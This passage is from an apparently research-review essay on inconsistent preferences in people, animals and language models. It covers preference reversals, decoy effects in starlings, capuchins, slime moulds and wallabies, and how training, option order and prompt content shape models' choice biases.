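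Birnbaum then asked 22 people each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, to find out whether a few people were consistently intransitive or many were occasionally intransitive. Seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed over the sessions. Answers to repeated questions were also not independent, which violates an assumption of the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used.

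Other researchers also think some cycles are real. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and found many individuals who predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. But a mixture of rankings can produce such violations, so this result doesn't settle the dispute.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times as additional evidence on whether noise causes cycles. People usually decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. If noise caused most cycles, a cycle should usually include at least one slow decision. But every decision was faster than the person's median in 54% of the cycles in one existing data set and 90% in another. People who switch between several clear rankings, and choose quickly under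 each, could also produce these fast cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues developed a stricter method to exclude that explanation too, and conclude that a substantial share of the violations reflect intransitive preferences.

A ranking or a mixture of rankings can explain most people's choices, but a minority probably have cyclical preferences for some sets of gambles. The size of that minority depends on the gambles and the error model.

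### Choosing and pricing

The contradiction between choosing and pricing has proved much harder to explain away. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971 that many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot at a large one, but put a higher price on the long shot. Very few showed the opposite pattern. The economists Grether and Plott expected the contradiction to disappear with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but found it again in 1979. Many later experiments have replicated it.

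Braga (2003) explains in *Preference Reversal* that such reversals seem to imply either intransitive preferences or a failure of procedure invariance. Preferences would be intransitive if, for example, a person preferred the long shot to £8, £8 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. This person's reported prices could both be accurate and still appear to contradict their direct choice between the bets.

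Experiments in the early 1990s did find more cycles of this kind than of the opposite kind, but noise can produce such an imbalance. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are indifferent between the two bets and value both at the same amount. The experimenter offers a slightly larger sum. People choose the long shot over this sum 27% of the time and the safer bet 7% of the time, because their choices are noisier when the long shot is involved. The cycle that matches the classic reversal then occurs with probability

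0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 12.6%

and the opposite cycle with probability

0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 2.6%

About 12 people would show the first cycle and about 3 the second. This imbalance would be significant on a standard test, even though nobody's underlying preferences form a cycle.

To avoid this problem, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated each person's values from repeated choices. In their second experiment, 184 participants considered a long shot with a 25% chance of £50 and a safer bet with an 80% chance of £12. They chose between each bet and a sure sum, for eight sums from £4 to £11, and made each of these choices four times. They also chose between the two bets eight times, and stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider. The researchers avoided words such as "price" and "sell", and always started the slider at zero.

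| | Values inferred from choices | Values stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who chose the safer bet but valued the long shot more | 12 | 117 |
| People who did the opposite | 1 | 1 |

The choices largely agreed with each other, so cycles can explain only a few of the reversals. Most came from the switch between choosing and stating a value. Occasional mistakes can't explain why 85 of the 184 people valued the long shot at more than £12 but chose the safer bet, which could pay at most £12, all eight times.

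The choice method could not produce a value above £11.50, which might have lowered the first figure in the table. But people chose the long shot over £11 only 14.8% of the time. Even if they had kept choosing it over larger sums, up to £50, at the same rate, the average would have risen only to about £12.

People who stated a high value for one long shot also usually stated a high value for another, with a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation between the two kinds of value for the same long shot was only 0.17. Hung found a similar pattern in language models, where results from similar instruments agreed closely and results from dissimilar ones hardly agreed at all. So a model whose prices contradict its choices isn't necessarily less consistent than a person.

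### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

These results have led to two accounts of how people answer questions about their preferences. In the first, people construct at least part of the answer on the spot, and the method of asking influences how they do it. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who have to name a price start from the largest prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. This inflates the price of a long shot more than that of a safer bet. When people choose between bets, they may pay more attention to the chance of winning. On this account, a person may have no single value for a bet that both methods could measure.

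Charles Plott proposed the second account, in which people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. Their early answers to unfamiliar questions contain many errors, and the inconsistencies should fade as people gain experience.

Spicer and colleagues found that people's choices became more consistent as they gained experience over the four rounds. Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* found that noise faded for some people but stayed high for others. But greater consistency doesn't show that people have discovered a preference. In Spicer and colleagues' experiment, choices came no closer to maximising expected value, or expected utility, which allows for a dislike of risk. Instead, people increasingly followed simple rules. They may have discovered that they preferred to choose that way, or they may have constructed a rule early on and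 repeated it.

A better test is whether people's answers to different methods of asking converge with practice. If people discover an existing preference, their prices and choices should move towards each other. If they construct a different answer for each method, practice could make both answers more precise without closing the gap. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants answered well over 100 questions, any of which could determine their payment, and their prices still contradicted their choices. This favours construction, but it isn't a full test of Plott's account, because participants saw no bets played out until the end. Loomes and Pogrebna take no position on which method reveals the "true" preference.

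### Where a matched human comparison is missing

To show that a model is more or less consistent than people, researchers need to give both the same questions in the same format. Cheung and colleagues did this with moral dilemmas. Cherep and colleagues did it only for their original product pairs. Peng and colleagues had digital twins predict particular people's answers rather than make their own choices.

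Three studies found large disagreements between methods of asking, but their results can't show whether models or people disagree with themselves more. Hung tested only models, as did Ford and colleagues. Loomes and Pogrebna tested only people, and used gambles instead of shutdown, flights or hotel rooms.

The proper human counterpart to a model's choice frequency is the variation in one person's answers to a repeated question. A 60–40 split among people can't substitute for it, even when the questions are identical, because the split may come from individuals who never change their answers. Most surveys ask each question only once, so they don't measure this variation.

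The kidney experiments measured this stability in people, so a researcher could give a model the same pairs of patients in the same shuffled formats. People could still look too consistent because they remember earlier answers, although Boerstler and colleagues tried to limit this by mixing the repeated pairs with dozens of new ones in every session.

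## What do inconsistent choices in animals reveal?

People and language models can read a description of an option, but an animal has to see, smell or try it, and that experience can change the animal. A starling that ate well during training will be less hungry when the test begins, and may then choose differently for a good reason. Hunger could explain several well-known reports of inconsistent choice in animals, but not all. Some of the exceptions come from organisms with a very simple nervous system or none.

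### Asking without words

Animals are tested in the same basic way as models, by offering the same options many times and counting the choices. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) used this method with starlings. Each option had a key of a particular colour, and pecking it produced a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay. In some trials only one key lit up, so the bird had to experience that option. In others, two or three keys lit up, and the first peck counted as the choice. Each treatment lasted 20 sessions, but the analysis used only the last five.

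Capuchin monkeys can see the options, so they need less training. In *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)*, Marini, Boschetti and colleagues (2022) first found two foods that each monkey liked unequally, then the amounts at which its preference switched from one to the other. Before adding a decoy, they checked that the monkey recognised it as worse than the option it was meant to make more attractive.

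Choice counts show which option an animal prefers, but not how much the difference matters to it. To measure that, researchers can make the animal work for access to an option, for example by pushing a door that gets heavier or pecking a key more times for each reward. The most work an animal will do for an option is comparable to the highest price a person will pay for something.

### Decoys in birds, worms and slime moulds

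Researchers have reported decoy effects in many species. Shafir, Waite and Smith found them in honeybees and gray jays in 2002. Hemingway (2021) cites later reports in slime moulds, frogs and fish, but notes that the conditions that produce the effects are still poorly understood.

In 2002, Bateson, Healy and Hurly offered wild hummingbirds artificial flowers containing sugar water. One held 15 microlitres at 40% sugar, and another held 45 microlitres at 30%. A decoy held 10 microlitres at 35%, so it was worse than the 40% flower in both volume and concentration, but sweeter than the 30% flower. Adding the decoy strengthened the birds' preference for the 30% flower. This is a repulsion effect, whereas an attraction effect would have favoured the 40% flower. A year later, the same researchers reported an attraction effect in hummingbirds.

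An earlier choice can also affect later ones when the rejected option is no longer there. In 2001, Waite gave two groups of gray jays 25 choices each between raisins in tubes. One group chose between one raisin and three, and the other between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 centimetres inside a tube and three raisins 70 centimetres inside, where a jay may feel less safe. The group that had previously been offered only single raisins chose the three raisins more often.

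To find out whether such effects depend on having neurons, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell without a brain, in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*. According to Discover, the slime moulds split evenly between two foods, but favoured one of them by about 80% to 20% when the researchers added a worse third food. The experiment included fed and starved slime moulds, and Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the decoy effect in the starved ones.

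A possible mechanism is competition between the cell's veins. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, explain that when a vein reaches food, more fluid flows through it and it thickens at the expense of others. This feedback can amplify a small difference between two foods. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) traces the roundworm's violations of transitivity, IIA and regularity to single sensory neurons, where one option alters the response to another.

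Insects have also made cyclic choices. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes intransitive choices by honeybees among artificial flowers that ranged from short with weak nectar to long with strong nectar. As in Tversky's gambles, each step along this range improved one feature and worsened the other. The same paper counts wasps as intransitive because they first searched mainly by the quantity of food and later by its location. This evidence is weaker because the wasps had gained experience in the meantime, and an animal that has learned where food usually appears has a reason to change its choice.

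### The hungry starling

Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a dinner guest who prefers lamb to ice cream before the meal, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. The guest's appetite changes between choices, so nobody would call the guest irrational, even though the choices seem to form a cycle. It is reasonable to expect consistent choices only if the chooser stays in the same state.

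To find out whether hunger could produce a false decoy effect, the researchers gave starlings two good options and one of two decoys.

| Option | Food (units) | Delay | Food per minute, including a 60-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Small meal | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Rich decoy | 5 | 20 s | 3.8 |
| Poor decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.9 |

Both meals provide half a unit of food per second of delay, and both decoys a quarter of a unit. Starlings are known to respond strongly to this ratio, so neither decoy should have been attractive. If there is an attraction effect, the rich decoy, which is a slower version of the large meal, should favour the large meal, and the poor decoy should favour the small one. But when the 60-second pause after every feeding is counted, the rich decoy supplied four times as much food as the poor one, so a bird trained with it would be less hungry.

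The first experiment on hunger used no decoys. Ten starlings chose between the two meals and also received free food, as much as one decoy or the other would have supplied. They preferred the large meal more strongly when they received less free food (p < 0.008). Hunger alone could therefore change their preference between the two meals.

Twelve other starlings then trained with the decoys. Six of them received extra food that cancelled the difference between the treatments. The other six tended to prefer the large meal more strongly in the treatment with the poor decoy (p = 0.06). This is the opposite of an attraction effect, but it is expected if hunger influenced the choices. The birds that received extra food showed no detectable difference in preference between the treatments (p = 0.68).

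The birds seemed to violate IIA and regularity only when the researchers compared choices made at different levels of hunger. Among the six birds without extra food, the small meal's share was higher in three-option trials with the rich decoy than in two-option trials from the poor-decoy treatment (p = 0.049), an apparent violation of regularity. The researchers found no violation when they compared two-option and three-option trials within the same treatment, where hunger was equal, and they found none in the six birds that got extra food.

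These groups are small, so the experiment could have missed a modest decoy effect. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another also doesn't show that the groups differ. The first experiment is the strongest evidence, because changing the birds' food intake reproduced the shift without any decoy.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the same explanation to the jays and hummingbirds. Before the final test, the jays that had chosen between one raisin and three had collected about 62 raisins each, while the others had collected 25. The jays with fewer raisins had more to gain from taking a risk for three. For the hummingbirds, the 40% flower yielded 81.9 joules per second, the 30% flower 92.0 and the decoy 59.5. The birds chose the decoy about 20% of the time. If they divided their remaining visits evenly between the other two flowers, adding the decoy would have lowered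 their intake by roughly 6%, which could have pushed them towards the more profitable 30% flower. This difference may be too small to matter, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues ask only for further analysis before anyone concludes that the birds violated rationality. They also say that hunger does not account for every inconsistency in animals.

Careless choice is another possible cause of inconsistency. Bateson (2002) offered starlings one option with a constant number of food pellets and two with variable numbers. The birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but their preference for their favourite option over their second choice was stronger when all three were available. Random pecks could have the same effect, just as random answers can shift a model's odds of choosing one option over another.

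### Framing in monkeys

A procedure can also introduce a difference in timing. In 2006, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos let capuchins trade tokens for food with two experimenters. One showed a single piece of apple and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. Both gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred to trade with the one who added food. This looks like a framing effect in which the monkeys treated the missing piece as a loss.

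In 2008, Silberberg and colleagues attributed the preference to a difference in how long the monkeys waited for food. If taking a piece away delays the meal, a monkey that dislikes waiting will avoid that experimenter. In 2011, the original researchers reported another framing effect, in which capuchins took more risks when the options looked like losses than when they looked like gains. This effect is harder to explain by a dislike of waiting, although a test with exactly matched waiting times would be more convincing.

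### Decoys in capuchins

Hunger is less of a problem in the capuchin experiments on decoys, because the researchers never deprived the animals of food and offered only a few small pieces at a time. In the 2022 experiment, 14 monkeys chose between two pieces of a favourite food and a larger amount of a less favoured one. When they had unlimited time, adding a decoy of one piece of the favourite food made them choose the two pieces more often. The decoy had no significant effect when they had to choose within 90% of their average response time.

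When a decoy resembled the less favoured option, the monkeys again chose the favourite food more often, which was the opposite of the intended effect. Marini and colleagues call this repulsion effect exploratory because it rests on only six animals. In most of the excluded cases, the decoy was also clearly worse than the favourite food.

In both results, the favourite food was chosen more often than before the decoy trials began, so a general drift towards that food could contribute to both. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* (Marini, Colaiuda and colleagues, 2024) reports such a drift in a later experiment, which offered 12 capuchins the same two options before and during the decoy sessions. With no decoy on the tray, the average share choosing the favourite food rose from 29% to 58%. Some drift is likely, because the researchers had picked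 an amount at which each monkey happened to favour the other food. But drift alone would not explain why time pressure removed the attraction effect in the 2022 experiment.

The 2024 experiment dealt with drift by mixing two-option and three-option trials in the same sessions, which also kept hunger about equal between the two types. Some decoys were worse than the option they resembled. Others were better but out of reach behind a transparent panel, which made them phantom decoys (options the chooser can perceive but not have). The table gives the average share of choices for the two pieces of favourite food.

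| Third option | Resembles the favourite food | Resembles the less favoured food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% |
| Worse, available | 69% | 26% |
| Worse, unavailable | 77% | 25% |
| Better, unavailable | 83% | 26% |

Every decoy shifted choices towards the option it resembled. Five of the six shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The sixth, a rise from 58% to 69%, narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.006, against a limit of 0.0042). When the decoy was changed to resemble the other food, that food gained instead, which neither carelessness nor a general drift would explain.

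The monkeys' choices may have a simpler explanation. The decoy always lay next to the option it resembled, so a monkey that reached for the part of the tray with the most of one food would make the same choices. Placing the decoy next to the other option in half the trials would test this.

Earlier experiments often found no decoy effect. Marini and colleagues list two, one with seven capuchins and another with 32 great apes. Rhesus macaques showed an attraction effect when they judged the size of shapes, but not in a later preference task. Marini and colleagues suspect that the experiments with food found no effect because the researchers had not first found the point at which each animal was nearly indifferent between the options. Huber and colleagues also make near-indifference a condition for decoy experiments on people.

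### Wallabies in the forest

Most decoy experiments use captive animals and simple options. Two experiments in a national park near Sydney instead tested a phantom decoy on free-ranging swamp wallabies, which find food mainly by smell.

Orlando, Banks and colleagues (2023), in *To eat, or not to eat*, offered wallabies two foods that differed in nitrogen, a valuable nutrient, and cineole, a toxin found in eucalyptus leaves. One food was low in both and the other was higher in both. A third food, the decoy, had the most nitrogen and the least cineole, but all except half a teaspoon was under a perforated lid. With the decoy present, wallabies were more likely to sniff or taste both of the other foods (p = 0.025), but the decoy did not significantly change which food they ate. In one of the two trials, the proportion that mainly ate the food low in both fell from about 60% to 30%, but with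 only 48 visits, chance could explain the drop (p = 0.07).

Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, ran a larger experiment at 45 feeding sites. They offered the wallabies two foods, with or without a third, unavailable food that was nutritionally similar to one of them, the target. Over 110 visits, including some in which all three foods were available, the wallabies' choices between the original two did not differ significantly across conditions (p = 0.28).

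The researchers then looked at how choices changed at each site, in case opposite shifts had cancelled out. Choices were more likely to change at sites where a wallaby had chosen the target when the decoy was absent than at sites where it had chosen the competitor (p = 0.044). Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the decoy drove wallabies away from the target.

However, switching rates can differ even if the decoy has no effect. This would happen if wallabies chose the competitor 60% of the time in both conditions, regardless of their earlier choices.

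| Choice without the decoy | Sites | Switch with the decoy | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Competitor | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The switching rates differ, but 24 sites switch in each direction, so the decoy has no overall effect. A fairer test would compare the number of switches in each direction. The experiment also treated each site as one animal, although the cameras could not show that the same wallaby returned.

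In pairwise tests before and after the main experiment, the wallabies preferred the nutritious food to both of the others, but when all three were available, they chose it first in only 8 of 32 visits. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three options may have overloaded the animals. The position of the foods may also have affected their choices. The researchers swapped the places of the other two foods each day but don't mention moving the nutritious one, and in 88% of visits, the wallabies ate the first food they walked to.

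### Ant colonies

Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, found that a decoy nest did not change an ant colony's choice of a new nest. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports Pratt's explanation that most ants know only one of the nests, so they cannot make a misleading comparison. But ants that choose alone are susceptible to decoys, according to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026).

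Separate evaluation also kept scores steady in the text classifier that Rajput and colleagues tested. But collective choice does not guarantee consistency. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts these ants, which avoid violating IIA in some situations, with slime moulds, which also decide without central control but do violate it.

### When inconsistency pays

Even an animal in a constant state may have a good reason to violate IIA or transitivity. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both. This is because the foods available now may vanish, better ones may reappear, and the current options can indicate what will be available soon.

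To take an invented example, suppose food A provides 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to eat, while food B provides 3 units and takes 2 minutes. If the animal expects to gain r units per minute afterwards, each minute spent eating costs it r. The net values are

A: 10 − 10r

B: 3 − 2r

With r = 0.5, A is worth 5 and B is worth 2, so the animal should eat A. Now suppose the animal finds food C, which provides 1 unit and takes 2 minutes. If C usually grows where food is plentiful, the animal should raise its estimate of r, say to 1. A is then worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth −1. The animal should switch from A to B because C is present, even though it has no reason to eat C. This switch violates both IIA and regularity, yet it maximises the animal's food intake.

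Preference cycles can arise in a related way. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains that an animal has to decide whether to eat a poorer food now or wait for a better one. For some food values and some chances that a food will appear or vanish, an animal following the best policy chooses food B over A, C over B, and A over C.

A rule that works in nature may also fail in an experiment. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), starlings chose between options with different chances of food. With one option, the birds got an early signal of whether food was coming, but they could not use the information. They strongly preferred this option although it led to food less often.

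In the wild, the information could be useful because a predator can abandon a chase once it knows the prey will escape. Suppose a chase takes 10 seconds and succeeds 20% of the time, but the predator can recognize failures immediately and give up. It then gets a meal for every 10 seconds of chasing. A chase that succeeds 50% of the time but gives no early information yields a meal only every 20 seconds on average. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait regardless, so the 20% option would give food only every 50 seconds on average.

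*Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* (2026) offers a similar explanation. It reports that mice changed how they foraged when there was food they could not reach (a "phantom decoy"), and argues that this may be a sensible response to signs of a missed opportunity.

These explanations show that an inconsistency need not be a defect, but they don't show that a particular one is useful. Almost any pattern of choice would be optimal in some environment. To support an adaptive explanation, researchers need to measure how options appear and disappear in the animal's habitat, then use those measurements to predict which inconsistencies should occur.

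### Hens and housing

Preference tests also influence decisions about how to keep animals. In 1965, a British government committee, judging comfort by human standards, recommended against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages. When Hughes and Black let hens choose in 1973, the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had favoured.

A hen's choice of one wire floor over another doesn't show that either is good enough, and a single test doesn't show that the preference is stable. When Dawkins offered hens a battery cage or an outdoor run in 1977, their choices depended partly on where they had lived. Hens accustomed to cages were less drawn to the run at first but more drawn to it after experiencing it, so counting only their first choices would have underestimated its appeal.

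Hens' choices also depend on their state. A hen about to lay an egg will push through a heavy door to reach a nest, but she may show little interest in it at other times. Averaging her choices over the day would make the nest seem unimportant. To rank several kinds of housing, researchers also have to test every pair and check that the hen's preferences are transitive. They should repeat each test with the hen in the same state, or a change in her needs could look like a cycle in her preferences.

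### What carries over to language models

The contents of a model's prompt can affect its choices much as hunger affects an animal's. Suppose a model works through a long series of tasks in one conversation. In one condition it chooses between proofreading and writing a limerick, and in the other it can also choose to sort lists. By the end, the second conversation may contain several sorted lists. If the model favours the limerick over proofreading more strongly in that conversation, the cause could be the earlier lists rather than the presence of a third option.

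The starling experiments suggest two controls. The first keeps the earlier conversation identical and changes only the final menu, like comparing two-option and three-option trials within the same treatment. The second inserts the sorted lists without ever offering sorting as a choice, just as the researchers gave the starlings free food. If the odds still change, the third option was not needed to shift them. These controls are easier with models than with birds, because a researcher can restart a model from exactly the same text as often as needed.

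Separate calls remove the effect of earlier tasks, but the added option is still part of the prompt, so its description alone might affect the choice. A phantom decoy can test this: the prompt could describe sorting in full and state that it is unavailable. If the odds between the other two tasks shift as much as when sorting is available, the description is enough to cause the effect.

The slime mould and the roundworm show that a decoy effect requires neither language nor deliberate reasoning. A decoy effect in a model is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons like a person, even if the effect has the same direction as in people. Similar choices can come from veins competing for fluid in a slime mould, a neuron responding to two odours in a roundworm, or a monkey comparing portions of food.

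The adaptive explanations apply less well to AI models. Natural selection favoured animals that found enough food in a changing environment, and a model has no such history. A model also usually learns about the options by reading descriptions, so it doesn't need to sample them and fill up on the better ones. But an extra option can still be informative, as it was for the animal that found food C. A model might take a third task as a hint about what the user wants or what will come next. Explaining in the prompt how the options were chosen, and that no further choices will follow, would make such guesses less likely.

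## Where do a model's inconsistencies come from, and do they fade?

A language model has no bodily states, such as hunger, that could change its preferences, so its inconsistencies must come from its training, from how it processes a prompt, or from the choices themselves. Each cause would produce a different pattern of inconsistencies.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Same direction and similar size as in people |
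| Instruction or preference training | Absent in the base model, present in the chatbot |
| Reading all options in one prompt | Effects of order and added options, even where people show none |
| Switching between learned characters or value systems | Consistent answers within a character, contradictions between characters |
| Near-indifference | Reversals only in close choices |

Several of these causes can operate at once. A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict large amounts of text. Instruction training then teaches it to respond to requests, and preference training rewards responses that people rate highly.

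### Before and after instruction training

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruction-trained versions. One test concerned the certainty effect. A model first chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The second pair multiplies both chances by four, so expected utility theory requires choosing the same prize both times. People tend to switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain.

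The researchers also added decoys to pairs of products. The table shows how much each change raised the share of the option it should favour, where 1 is the maximum.

| | Certainty | Decoy for the dearer product | Decoy for the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-003 (trained) | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (trained) | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
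| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (trained) | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction and preference training introduce or amplify biases. The certainty effect fits this conclusion in all three model families, although the increase from T5 to Flan-T5 was not significant. The decoy results are mixed.

A base model can get a low score without choosing consistently. GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. When the options are shown in every possible order, a model that does this picks the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option prompts. Its decoy score is therefore 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, which almost exactly matches the reported result. The same habit gives a certainty score of zero, so later training may have created the certainty effect, or it may only have made the model's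 choices depend on the money.

Flan-T5's −0.18 has a different explanation. The model already chose the more expensive product nearly 100% of the time, so adding a decoy could only lower that share.

Cheung and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas provides better evidence that training can create an inconsistency. According to PsyPost, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version leaned towards inaction and towards answering "no". The base version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did neither. Centaur had learned to answer such questions and still lacked the biases, so the base version probably didn't look unbiased just because it answered haphazardly. The content of the later training therefore seems to matter.

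Imitation is also a poor explanation for the leaning towards "no", because people show little of it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for four chatbots. The evidence that models have a stronger omission bias than people is narrower. *OMIT the Action* (2026) criticises the earlier work that found this for using only 13 paired vignettes and few model families.

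### Swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, who wrote *Instructed to Bias* with a fourth author, later tested its conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. If instruction data determine the biases, models finetuned on the same data should have similar scores, whereas if pretraining does, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

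On average, models with the same base had scores 11% closer to each other than to those of models with the other base, whereas models that shared instruction data were only 4% closer. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

An 11% difference is modest, so the choice of base model leaves most of the variation in the scores unexplained. The 32 biases also include stereotyping and other tendencies that have little to do with inconsistent preferences. Because OLMo and T5 have different architectures, the experiment can't separate the effect of training text from the effect of architecture.

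The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. OLMo and T5 both had certainty scores near zero before instruction training (0.00 and 0.09). Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.13, in the opposite direction from humans, and T5 scored 0.17. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. Instruction training seems to bring out a tendency whose direction depends on the base model. The experiment didn't vary preference training, so it doesn't show whether that adds its own biases.

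Pretraining could give a model a bias by teaching it to imitate human text. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, consider this likely because people write the training text, the instructions and the feedback. But OLMo's negative score is hard to explain as imitation of human behaviour.

### Order and the rest of the prompt

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes some order effects to causal masking, a feature of most language models that lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. A model therefore processes the second option in light of the first, but not the reverse. This asymmetry does not depend on the model's training data.

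The evidence partly fits this account. GPT-3's habit of picking the last option appeared before instruction training, and *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that label order was the main influence on the base version of Llama 3 8B in simple games. Instruction training weakened the biases overall, but the trained version also responded to the behaviour the prompt favoured. So later training is not the original source of these order effects, though it can change their size.

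Causal masking, which lets a model use only earlier text when it processes each token, can't by itself determine which position the model favours. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second of two rewards and a small Qwen model towards the first, although both work under this restriction. The restriction probably makes order effects possible, and training determines their direction.

Effects of added options fit the same explanation. When Rajput and colleagues had a classifier score each label separately, the shifts almost vanished. This shows that the effect depends on evaluating the options together, which is also true of decoy effects in people, but it doesn't explain why an added option helps one existing option more than another.

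### Characters

A model that has learned to write like many different people might answer as one of them in one call and as another in the next. Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of rankings that has this form, but most of Wasson and colleagues' data don't fit any such mixture.

In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) told four models to adopt one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, or its opposite. The models then acted as college admissions officers. The anchoring test measured how much a decision about one student influenced the decision about the next.

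GPT-4o had an anchoring score of 0.11 with no assigned trait and 0.34 when assigned agreeableness. Assigning neuroticism to Llama 3 8B raised its score from 0.06 to 0.84. But the five traits barely changed the score of Llama 3 70B, which stayed between −0.20 and −0.26.

The framing test compared "Would you admit this student?" with "Would you reject this student?" GPT-4o's score was −0.063 without a trait and between −0.008 and 0.002 with one. Opposite traits moved the score toward zero by about the same amount, so the content of the traits is probably not the cause. Any extra instruction might have had the same effect, and adding an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would test this.

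Even the large anchoring effects show only that a prompt can change a model's behaviour by assigning it a character, not that the model switches between characters when the prompt stays the same.

### Close choices

Near-indifference between two options makes a model's inconsistency easier to see, but it can't be the whole cause. Suppose a new wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a model chooses proofreading. If the model previously chose proofreading 50% of the time, the rate rises to 62%, but if it chose proofreading 95% of the time, the rate rises only to 97%. Near-indifference explains why the same shift in log-odds changes the first rate more, but something else must explain why the wording favours proofreading.

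When a model is nearly indifferent between options, the same influence seems to have a larger effect on its choice, not just a more visible one. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the sentences about shoppers shifted the log-odds more when the choice was close. The order effects in shopping agents also grew when the products had equal ratings and prices. But the useless third portfolio tested by Buchanan and Foster shifted some models' odds enough to reverse choices that are not particularly close.

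Logits are the last step before a model's answer, so they don't show where a shift begins. Researchers would have to look at the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes before the logits. If a decoy changed the activations that represent an option's quality, it would have changed how the model evaluates the option. If it changed only the later steps that select a letter, the evaluation might have stayed the same.

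### Larger and newer models

Greater capability doesn't reduce every bias. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. The other ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and had correct answers. The researchers classified each response as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither.

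One of the preference questions describes the same final outcomes in two ways. In the first version, the model receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

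Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. The table shows how many questions each model mostly answered in the stated way.

| Claude | Human-like preferences (of 6) | Gemini | Rational beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (older) | 1 | Gemini 1.0 Pro (older) | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (small) | 3 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (small) | 5 |
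| Claude 3 Opus (large) | 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (large) | 10 |

Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find correct answers. Models may also be recalling answers from their training data, because the prompts used the psychologists' original questions. A larger model may be better at recalling both the correct answers to the belief questions and the choices most people made in the preference questions.

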